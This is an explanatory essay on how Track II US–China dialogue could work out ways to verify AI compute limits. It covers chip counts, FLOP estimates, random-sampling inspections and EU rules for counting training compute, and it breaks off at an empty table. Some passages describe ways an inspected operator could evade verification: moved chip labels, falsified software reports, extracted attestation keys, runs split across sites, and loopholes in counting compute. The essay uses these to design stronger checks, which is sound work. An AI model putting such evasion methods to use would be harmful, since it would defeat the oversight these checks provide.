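# Unofficial US–China dialogue on verifying AI compute: what verification could mean and what has been tried

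## Background: unofficial diplomacy and AI compute

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on artificial intelligence, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that President Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" in November but gave no details. Neither government has made public any arrangement for verifying the other's AI compute, meaning the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the servers and data centres that house those chips.

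Verifying compute would mean checking a claim such as "this data centre holds 10,000 chips" or "nobody here trained a model above a certain size" against evidence that the country making it could not easily fake. Before diplomats can negotiate such checks, someone has to find out which would work and which each country could tolerate. American and Chinese specialists who do not speak for their governments are one group that could do this.

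### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats sort talks by how closely the people in the room speak for their states. The boundaries are loose in practice, and organisers sometimes use the labels generously, but the usual differences are these:

| | Who attends | On whose authority | What participants may repeat | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track I | Serving officials, with experts as advisers | Their governments', under instructions | Whatever the governments agree to release | Joint statements, agreements, treaties |
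| Track 1.5 | Serving officials and outside experts together | Their own; the officials usually attend in a private capacity | Usually the ideas, without the speakers' names | Unattributed summaries, private notes to ministries |
| Track II | Scholars, scientists, engineers, former officials | Their own; they cannot commit a government | Usually the ideas, without the speakers' names | Public summaries, joint papers |

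Suppose four people meet in Singapore to discuss whether foreign inspectors could read the serial numbers of the chips in one Chinese and one American data centre. Reed works at the US State Department, Liu works at the Chinese foreign ministry, Cole designs servers for an American company, and Chen teaches computer engineering at a university in Beijing.

If the meeting is Track I, Reed reads out a proposal that several agencies in Washington have cleared. Liu replies that Beijing will study it. He says no more because his instructions go no further, and because the Americans would treat any concession he hinted at as an offer from China. Cole and Chen sit behind the officials and speak when asked. The two sides may agree on one sentence of text that day, or on none.

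In a Track 1.5 meeting all four sit at the same table, and the two officials explain at the start that they have come as individuals. Liu remarks that serial numbers would probably trouble his colleagues less than photographs of the building would. Reed can take the remark home as a hint worth testing, but she cannot hold China to it. (The private capacity is partly a polite fiction. Both officials go back to their ministries on Monday and choose their words with that in mind.)

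Reed and Liu do not attend a Track II meeting. Cole and Chen do, and they spend two days discussing how an operator might cheat, for instance by moving labels from one chip to another or by having its own software report false numbers. They then write a six-page paper describing a check that would detect moved labels but might miss false numbers. Reed and Liu may read the paper and are free to ignore it.

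That freedom is much of what attracts governments. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss the Track II dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Both men take part in the dialogue and have served in the US government. Edelman says such meetings explore policy ideas while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes". He says serving officials have no time for the long discussions and detailed studies that a new subject needs, so they rely on outsiders for them. Hass has met plenty of scepticism about such dialogues, inside and outside government. Edelman replies that participants in a Track II can never claim more access than those in a Track I, and that the most they can hope for is to contribute better ideas.

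Many unofficial meetings encourage candour by adopting the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or which institution that person came from. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such meetings, recommends a rule of this kind and suggests that organisers consider keeping the list of participants confidential too. It warns, however, that outsiders may find an anonymous meeting less credible. Organisers can still publish a summary afterwards, called a readout, which lets experts and officials in each country know that people on the other side share a worry. This makes it harder for either country to excuse inaction by claiming that the other would never reciprocate.

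Confidentiality also limits the public record, so if no readout mentions chip verification, that is only weak evidence that participants didn't discuss it.

### What "unofficial" means in each country

Hass describes Track II participants as former officials and experts without a government affiliation. The description fits most American participants reasonably well, though some hope to hold office again. It fits the Chinese participants less well, because many work at state universities or state-funded institutes.

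Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. They cite the Chinese government's stronger political influence over universities and companies. They also cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental body that receives money from the central government and the city of Beijing and was also one of the leading developers of frontier AI models when they wrote. They doubt that the United States has an equivalent. A researcher from the academy can still attend a Track II meeting, because the format only requires participants to speak in a personal capacity and does not exclude people with close professional contacts with officials.

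The imbalance does affect how participants interpret one another. Suppose Chen says that inspectors could read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Her listeners might take this as her own engineering judgement, a view her ministry is happy for her to express, or a message it asked her to deliver, and she may not be free to tell them which. A Chinese participant may also mistake a former American official's enthusiasm for a signal from Washington, when that official lost all influence there at the last election. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to ensure participants understand the limits of each other's influence, so that trust survives when an institution later acts against what its own member said.

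Unofficial dialogue can still be useful. At the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, the Soviet participants also had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. Such ties may even help, since they shorten the route from the meeting to a ministry. But they probably also make it riskier to speak frankly, especially about subjects like the weak points of a country's own data centres. Americans instead risk being accused at home of dealing improperly with an adversary, or being suspected by officials of running a private foreign policy.

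### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. One example is the H200, made by the American company Nvidia. It is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under approved export licences, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At its peak, one H200 carries out roughly 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work, and it draws up to 700 watts.

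A server is the computer that houses the chips. A common design holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and fast connections. Some newer designs connect dozens of chips in a cabinet so tightly that they behave almost like one machine. A cluster is a group of servers on a shared high-speed network, which lets a single program run across all of them. In a large training run, the network matters as much as the chips, because the chips must constantly exchange partial results and a slow link leaves them idle. A data centre is the building that houses the servers and network, with their power supply and cooling. It may contain several clusters, and a cluster may also spread over several buildings.

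10,000 H200s would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Excluding cooling, the chips could draw 7 megawatts, about the average consumption of 6,000 American homes. A verifier can look for evidence at each level: a serial number on the chip, a seal on the server, traffic on the cluster's network, and the electricity entering the building.

### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights, and a program that applies them to an input. Training is computation that changes those numbers. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this cycle many times, using the next batch each time.

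Inference is running a model without changing its weights, for example to answer a customer's question. The distinction between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model first produces many attempts at a task (which is inference) and the developer's software then adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts scored.

The same chips can train AI models and serve them to customers, which complicates verification. A cluster that serves customers during the day can train a new model at night. A verifier who counts the chips can therefore work out the most their owner could have done with them, but learns little about what the owner did.

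A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The total number of FLOP is the usual measure of the size of a training run. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. Take the 10,000 chips above, assume that they reach 40 per cent of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, and run them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

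10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about two and a half years. A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but it can't extend training by much if it wants to keep up with competitors.

### Why compute attracts verifiers

A state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust its rival to do the same, because it could fall behind by holding back alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, sets out this argument for verification. The argument supports verification in general, but does not explain why verifiers should look at chips when any danger would come from the models.

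AI models are hard to track because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector who watched a company delete its weights could not tell whether another copy existed. Algorithms are even harder to track, because an engineer can remember a better training method and use it at a new employer.

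AI chips are physical objects that can be in only one place at a time. They need a building, draw power and give off heat, and a country that wants more has to buy or make them. They matter in large quantities, and Baker and colleagues study only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, a scale that includes frontier development and mass deployment but excludes smaller users. They also point out that very different rules raise much the same practical problem. Whether two states agree on safety tests before deployment or on limits to military use, their inspectors must first establish which models, data and code were involved. All three are used together on the chips, so access to compute could help verify many possible agreements, including those that don't cap the size of a training run.

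Compute has also traditionally seemed a good target for verification because it has few suppliers. Nvidia designs a large share of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. In principle, a verifier could start from sales records and ask where each chip went.

That starting point looked less secure by the end of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as A News reported in *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The same report describes Chinese companies turning to domestic hardware. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using chips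 from Huawei. A handful of Chinese companies may still account for most of the domestic supply, but their records are in China, and Washington cannot get them from Nvidia. A count would therefore depend much more on what Beijing chose to declare.

Chips and their users can also be in different countries. According to A News, the United States recently moved to stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third-country data centres, which suggests that renting is a real option. Even a complete count of the chips in China could therefore understate the compute available to Chinese developers.

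Baker and colleagues caution that even proof that a model was trained with fewer than a set number of operations would not show that the limit addressed the danger behind it. This problem grows as algorithms improve, because developers can get more capability from the same hardware. When the paper appeared, many of the verification tools it surveys either did not exist or had not been tested under stress.

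Building and testing them would require knowledge that governments mostly lack. In the Brookings conversation, Edelman says that AI is largely a private-sector invention, with help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it. The person who knows whether an operator could forge a chip's serial number is likely to be an engineer at the company that made the chip or runs the cluster. But Edelman says that "intergovernmental" generally means companies are not invited. He was talking about the United Nations, and a bilateral delegation can bring advisers, but a Track II meeting can include those engineers from the start.

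Guest and colleagues advise organisers to set guidelines against sharing technical specifics and to keep to conceptual questions, so that a meeting about safety does not spread the know-how for building more powerful systems. A meeting on verification would have difficulty following this advice in full. Participants could avoid training methods without much loss, but they could not judge a method for checking chips without discussing in some detail how the chips work.

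## What it means to verify a claim

Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence that could show it to be false. Between states, the claim is usually that a country is following a rule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The side that makes the claim is the inspected party, and the side or body that checks it is the verifier. In a bilateral agreement, the United States and China would probably each have both roles.

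A state can do some checking without a rival's cooperation, such as estimating the size of a data centre from satellite images. But Harack and colleagues argue that such methods cannot reliably establish what the chips inside computed, because the same hardware can run very different programs. Spies may sometimes find out, although a government that announces their findings may expose them. Verifying claims about how a country uses its AI compute therefore requires the inspected party's help. That party may have its own reason to help, since verification also lets a state that follows the rules prove it.

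### Neighbouring ideas

People often use "verification" loosely for activities that supply evidence or that follow from a finding. A data centre with 10,000 chips can illustrate the differences.

An operator that publishes its chip count and electricity bill is being transparent, but outsiders have only its word that the figures are true. Verification can work with very little transparency. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. For example, inspectors might confirm that a site holds fewer chips than an agreed limit without learning the exact number.

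Monitoring is the continuing collection of evidence, such as readings from a meter on the building's grid connection. The readings help to verify something once someone compares them with a claim, for example that half the chips were switched off in May. (Harack and colleagues count monitoring as a weaker form of verification, so the boundary is partly a matter of taste.)

Model evaluation means testing how an AI model behaves. Evaluators might ask a model at the data centre for help in making a pathogen and record how much help it gives. Their result applies only to the model they tested, and the operator could have given them a harmless one while running another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats the authenticity of an evaluation as something to verify separately. Evaluators also have limited access. According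 to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), developers generally let them question a model but not examine its training data, algorithms or weights.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed report by a device about its identity or the software it runs. A chip in the data centre might send a signed message containing its serial number and software version. A valid signature shows that the sender held that chip's secret key. If the operator extracts the key, it can send the same message from another computer, so the reliability of the evidence depends on how well the key is protected.

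Enforcement is what governments do about a violation, such as cutting off the operator's supply of new chips. Baker and colleagues separate it from verification, following nuclear practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves the penalties to others. Some proposed hardware would both verify and enforce, for instance by disabling a chip when someone removes it from its approved server. An agreement can also make it a violation for an operator to refuse entry to inspectors, even if they have not found an excessive training run.

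### From a worry to a verifiable claim

No inspector could check the assurance "We are not training a dangerous model", even though one government might well want it from another. Harack and colleagues consider an agreement verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that could reach the verifier. This requirement rules out claims about intentions, although they accept that declarations of intent can help to build norms.

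Suppose that Cole and Chen, the two engineers from the Track II meeting in Singapore, try to repair the sentence. They start with "dangerous", because two honest experts could examine the same model and disagree. They need something measurable that tends to go with danger, and they choose the size of the training run. For the sake of the example, they set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP:

> We are not training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

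Cole asks who "we" are. An official could make this statement in good faith while a company he had never heard of was breaking the limit. Chen suggests naming the hardware instead:

> Nobody is using the 10,000 chips in the annex to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

"Is using" covers only the moment of inspection, so an operator could pause a run when the inspectors arrived and resume it when they left. The claim needs dates. But a run could begin before the first date, or continue in another building. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train one model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. A verifier would then have to work out whether jobs at different places and times belonged to the same model. Cole and Chen avoid the problem by limiting all the training at the site added together:

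> Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, the 10,000 chips in the annex performed no more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training in total.

This version is easier to check, but it changes the policy. It would forbid a hundred harmless projects that together exceeded the limit, and it would let a developer split one large run among several sites that each stayed below the limit.

They still have to decide what counts as training, and they agree to include the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Then Chen asks for an exception, because the operator will want some chips for confidential projects. He proposes 200. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 200 chips could perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, or 6 per cent of the limit, so Cole can live with that. He could not accept "except for national security work", which has no upper bound and would make the rest of the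 sentence worthless. They finish with this:

> Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, the 10,000 chips in the annex performed no more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training in total. Training includes generating attempts for reinforcement learning. The limit does not cover the 200 chips marked in the annex.

Evidence could now refute the claim. For example, reliable records might show that the unmarked chips had performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training by the middle of March. Whether a verifier could obtain such records depends on access and equipment.

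Larger exceptions are harder to judge. Harack and colleagues consider a perfect verification system that covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware, but they give no general rule for how concerning the other 20 per cent would be. If the claim is precise, it is at least possible to calculate what the excluded chips could do. If the exception covered 2,000 of the 10,000 chips, those chips would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP of training, which is too long to finish within the quarter but short enough to do twice in a year.

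Other policy goals also have to be translated into specific limits. Baker and colleagues suggest that a promise to restrict military AI could become a limit on training with weapons data. They add that small models may be enough for narrow military uses, and a rule written for large models would not cover them. Where a rule can't target an activity precisely, they recommend setting thresholds cautiously and reassessing them as knowledge improves.

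### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues, who adapted a framework from the IAEA, want verifiers to check for both. Suppose a declaration lists 10,000 chips by serial number, and inspectors find every one in its stated place. The list is correct, but it is incomplete if the operator has another 2,000 chips that it didn't declare.

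Correctness is easier to check than completeness because inspectors know from each entry where to go and what to look for. Completeness is the claim that no other chips exist. One unlisted chip would refute it, but a search that finds none proves little unless the inspectors looked everywhere chips could be. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has none.

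The limited supply of computing time at a declared site makes the problem more manageable. Ignoring the exempt chips, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours at 40 per cent efficiency, and 2.8 million even if every chip ran at peak speed without a pause. If the verifier can confirm that 19 million chip-hours went to something other than training, the remaining 2.6 million are too few for a violation, however the operator used them. The verifier has to be right about the 19 million, and Scher and Thiergart, who describe this kind of argument, warn that it is hard to make with most methods of classifying what chips are doing.

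For a whole country, the verifier may not know the total amount of compute. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as separate types of violation, and detecting each takes different methods. A state might even manufacture chips in secret. Harack and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones, so a verifier can at least roughly estimate what it could be missing.

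A state that intends to cheat will look for the weakest check. If a violation has a 95 per cent chance of discovery at a declared site and a 30 per cent chance at a hidden one, the state would do better to build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole system is then roughly as good as the 30 per cent check. More precise inspections at declared sites would add little until the search for hidden ones improved. They also note that a state could split the violation between declared and hidden sites so that neither part looked large. One remedy is to set the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

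### Errors, delays and the size of a violation

Any real verification system will miss some violations and sometimes flag an honest party. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told Congress in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He was defending a nuclear missile treaty with the Soviet Union, and argued that its successive layers of procedures would be enough.

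Reducing missed violations tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose inspectors flag every night on which a data centre draws more than 5 megawatts, assuming that customer demand falls at night while a training run continues. If they lower the threshold to 4 megawatts, they will catch smaller runs, but they will also flag nights when the operator is serving customers in another time zone.

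A false alarm means one government wrongly suspects another of cheating, so agreements need a way to respond without making an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification. If doubts remain, the next step could be a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in a narrow area or a temporary pause of the chips. One precedent is the treaty that made South-East Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which provides for fact-finding missions to resolve ambiguous situations, according to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms.

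How quickly a violation is detected also matters. All 10,000 chips together could perform 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about 29 days. Inspectors who came once a quarter might discover the violation two months after the developer had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. The discovery could still justify a penalty, and the prospect of a penalty might deter the developer, but the model would already exist. Similarly, how often nuclear inspectors must check depends partly on how long a state would need to build a weapon. Verifiers generally want evidence quickly, but inspected parties often prefer to hold it back for a while because the delay eases their security concerns. Harack and colleagues suggest that both may still gain from speed, because cheating is less attractive when the other side can respond quickly.

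Governments must also decide how large a violation has to be before it matters. Baker and colleagues note that sampling and approximate measurements may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Past treaties have not followed a single standard. Harack and colleagues write that states spent decades solving the verification problem before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

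### How many checks are enough

The world already has millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect all of them frequently. The obvious alternative is to inspect a random sample. Harack and colleagues cite calculations by Yonadav Shavit, whose paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers how many inspectors would be needed for a given chance of catching a violation.

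Let f be the fraction of a large fleet of chips that is in violation. A randomly chosen chip is compliant with probability 1 − f, and n random choices all turn out to be compliant with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If the verifier wants a probability p of finding at least one violation, it needs (1 − f)ⁿ to be no larger than 1 − p. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

For p = 95% and f = 1%, that is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so the verifier needs 299 checks. Other cases work the same way:

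| Fraction in violation | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so 299 checks work about as well for a million chips as for a hundred thousand. A small fleet needs somewhat fewer checks because the verifier does not check the same chip twice. Finding at least one of 10 offending chips among 10,000 would take about 2,590 checks, rather than the 2,995 the formula gives.

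If 1 per cent of the chips were in violation, 299 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding none does not mean that the operator is 95 per cent likely to be honest.

Chips are a sensible unit to sample for a claim about numbers or locations. For Cole and Chen's claim about training, the verifier would instead sample chip-hours and test whether the operator's record of each was true. If the records showed a cluster only serving customers when it had performed 10²⁵ FLOP of training at 40 per cent efficiency, about 32 per cent of them would be false, and eight random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. If the developer spread the same run evenly across a million chips, the fraction would fall to 0.32 per cent and the verifier would need about 930 checks. Harack and colleagues similarly expect that testing a random share of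 small jobs would be enough to catch a large run split into many pieces.

These small numbers are enough only if the verifier has random access, meaning that every chip or chip-hour has the same chance of selection and the operator does not learn the choice in time to hide anything. If the operator can keep inspectors out of one hall, no number of checks elsewhere will reveal what is there. Opening 38 eight-chip servers is also not equivalent to making 304 random checks. If the 100 offending chips in a fleet of 10,000 are all in 13 servers, the chance of opening at least one of those servers is only about one in three. Chips must also stay where they are during an inspection, or the operator could show the same compliant ones twice.

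The formula also works only if the test is reliable. If the test detects only half of the violations in the chips checked, the verifier has to halve f, and 299 checks become 598. If the operator can evade the test every time, extra checks achieve nothing. More checks also produce more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant chips will produce about three false alarms in 299 checks of a fully compliant fleet. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one compliant chip in 5,800, unless inspectors had a second method for retesting flagged chips.

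For a large training run, the number of checks is probably a smaller obstacle than getting random access and building a test that a capable state cannot fool.

### Checking that computations follow rules

Harack and colleagues treat verification of the hardest AI agreements as one general problem, which is how a state can show that its computations followed agreed rules. Whether a rule limits the size of a training run or forbids certain training data, the verifier needs a trustworthy record of what the chips did and a way to check the record against the rule.

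Engineers could start building the equipment for recording and testing before diplomats had settled the rules. Software can also keep secrets better than a human inspector, who remembers whatever he happens to see. In his 2026 article, Harack points out that both sides can inspect every byte of a testing program before it runs, and can design it to retain and transmit only the result. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for computations in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. That forecast depends on political will and on equipment that nobody has yet deployed for this purpose.

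The approach works less well outside data centres. A drone may run its AI model on an onboard chip, and no army will readily let a rival examine it. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons, even after the same five years.

Some rules also depend on facts outside the computation. A computer network's owner and a thief could send identically worded requests to find weaknesses in the network, so a record of the request and the answer would not show whether the use was legitimate. Rules about who may own an AI company, or how well it must guard its model weights, would need other kinds of evidence too.

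Harack warns that an inspected party that knows the details of a test can produce computations that pass it while defeating its purpose. The verifier therefore has reason to keep some test questions secret, and some may be too dangerous to share, such as those that probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons. But the inspected party then cannot read everything that will run against its models, and it may suspect that a question was written to extract a secret. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the inspected party confirm that the test can return only a very small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail.

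## How training compute is defined and counted

Cole and Chen's draft claim allows 10²⁵ FLOP of training but includes no method for counting them. Two delegations could agree on that number and still mean very different limits, because engineers estimate the size of a training run in more than one way and disagree about which work to count. A limit on training would need its own shared glossary, like those American and Chinese experts have compiled for nuclear security and for AI.

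The European Union has had to answer many of these questions for its AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of the largest models. In guidelines on the act, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method puts the earlier calculation for 10,000 H200s into a general form, with four numbers to multiply:

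operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed achieved, 40 per cent in that example. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

For the H100, the predecessor of the H200, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of these chips, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size performs:

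16,384 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.48 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

It would need about 15.4 million seconds, or 179 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 H100s, the size xAI's Memphis cluster reached in July 2024, the same run would take about 29 days.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to learn, because it depends on the operator's software and network. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Inspectors who knew only that 16,384 H100s had trained for 179 days could narrow the total only to between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the delegations agreed to assume 40 per cent for everyone, an operator that achieved only 25 per cent would have operations its chips never performed counted against its allowance. This would most disadvantage the side with slower networks and less mature software.

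### Counting from the model

A dense language model uses all its parameters on every piece of text. For such a model, the usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a dense model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

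The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues compare this with 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require.

The two methods agree less closely with each other. Among 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap reached 2. The hardware method can include work that the model-based formula leaves out, such as calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. Its estimate is also off by a factor of two if someone uses the peak speed for 8-bit numbers when the chips worked with 16-bit ones. The model-based formula is less reliable for very long texts, or for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

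Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both the hardware-based estimate and the estimate from parameters and tokens, and investigate large differences. But engineers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens their cluster processes each second. The hardware estimate then equals 6 × parameters × tokens even if the developer lied about the tokens, so a verifier would need an independent measurement of utilisation.

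The agreement would also have to say what happens when one estimate is above the limit and the other below it. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues would average the two estimates, but their main text calls for the geometric mean and their annex for the harmonic mean. (For a typical gap the two differ by less than 2 per cent, though a treaty would still have to name one.)

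Governments would probably find the hardware method easier to accept, because it reveals how many chips were used and for how long, while the other method reveals a model's design and the size of its dataset. But the hardware method cannot separate different kinds of work on the same chips, so it becomes less useful as an agreement exempts more activities.

### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts a computation if it directly updates the model's parameters or creates inputs for those updates that depend on the model's current state. Both rules leave out exploratory research and failed experiments. This favours a side with plenty of chips, which can try many methods before the counted run begins.

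Chips can compute at different precisions, using numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the length typically doubles the number of operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions. Under this rule, a chip that trains with 8-bit numbers reaches the limit sooner, but the number of operations allowed stays the same. If the delegations counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, they would double the number allowed for whichever side had the chips and software to train reliably at 8 bits.

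Sparse models make a much larger difference. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of these groups for each token. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them gives 1.2 × 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, as does *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a paper that estimates the compute used in each stage of training. This method is better because it approximates the computation the chips actually perform. Counting all parameters would most disadvantage developers who had adopted sparse models to make do with fewer chips.

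A developer can also combine several models into one. Suppose it trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and uses them as the experts of a larger model. The Commission would add up the compute behind all the combined weights and get 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would generally count only the largest component, which keeps the new model below a limit of 10²⁶. They argue that combining models adds less capability than the total compute implies, but concede that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute. The loophole would be most useful to a side with enough chips to train ten large models at once.

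Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, makes it unclear whose compute counts toward a limit. If a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes all the compute ever used to train a model, a university that fine-tunes a published model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a week breaks the limit. If the earlier training does not count, the side with fewer chips can start from its rival's published model and add almost 10²⁶ FLOP of its own. Cole and Chen's sentence avoids the problem because it covers only what certain chips did in three months, regardless of the model's history.

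For reinforcement learning, Cole and Chen agreed to count the attempts a model generates, which can take more compute than the updates. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts two operations per parameter for each token the model generates, two for checking that token against a reference copy of the model, and six for the update. Updates make up only 60 per cent of the total even if the developer uses every attempt. If the developer generates 16 attempts for each one used in training, generation takes 32 operations per parameter for each token used, while the update takes six. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on training with hard problems, counts rejected attempts in the same way. The difference was larger for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games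 and about 10¹¹ to learn from it.

A limit that counted only the compute used to update the model, and not the compute used to generate the attempts it learns from, would have missed nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Leaving out the attempts would favour the side with more chips, even if many were slow or far apart, because attempts are usually text and easy to send over ordinary networks. Other models may also help score the attempts. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula and separately counts 32 chips that ran a judging model, for the whole of each reinforcement-learning stage. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train such a judge.

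The two sets of rules conflict on synthetic data, meaning training examples that an AI model has produced. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the data, including examples the developer threw away, unless the data are publicly accessible. Suppose a dense model with 400 billion parameters writes 50 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating all the tokens takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer would use 40 per cent of a 10²⁶ limit before training begins. Erben and colleagues would not count this compute, because other developers could reuse the data and an auditor can hardly tell who or what wrote them. Excluding it favours the side with more chips for generating and filtering text. The Commission's rule also has a loophole, because a developer that publishes the data does not have to count the compute that generated them.

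Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In one version, the student writes text and the teacher scores every token. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) estimates the compute this takes with a rule of thumb that running a model on a text uses a third as much compute as training it on that text. By that rule, if a dense teacher has a trillion parameters and a dense student has 20 billion, the teacher's scoring accounts for more than 90 per cent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would count the scoring, but neither they nor the Commission would count the teacher's original training. That seems reasonable if the teacher also had to respect the limit. If the teacher was trained before the agreement, the exemption would favour whichever side had already trained the larger model.

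For most of these activities, the broader interpretation limits the advantage of having more chips. It also requires the verifier to track more kinds of work.

### Compute thresholds in law

Existing laws use compute to determine which developers have duties, and none of those below bans a training run because of how much compute it uses. They still show which definitions of training compute legislators have been willing to put into law.

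| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
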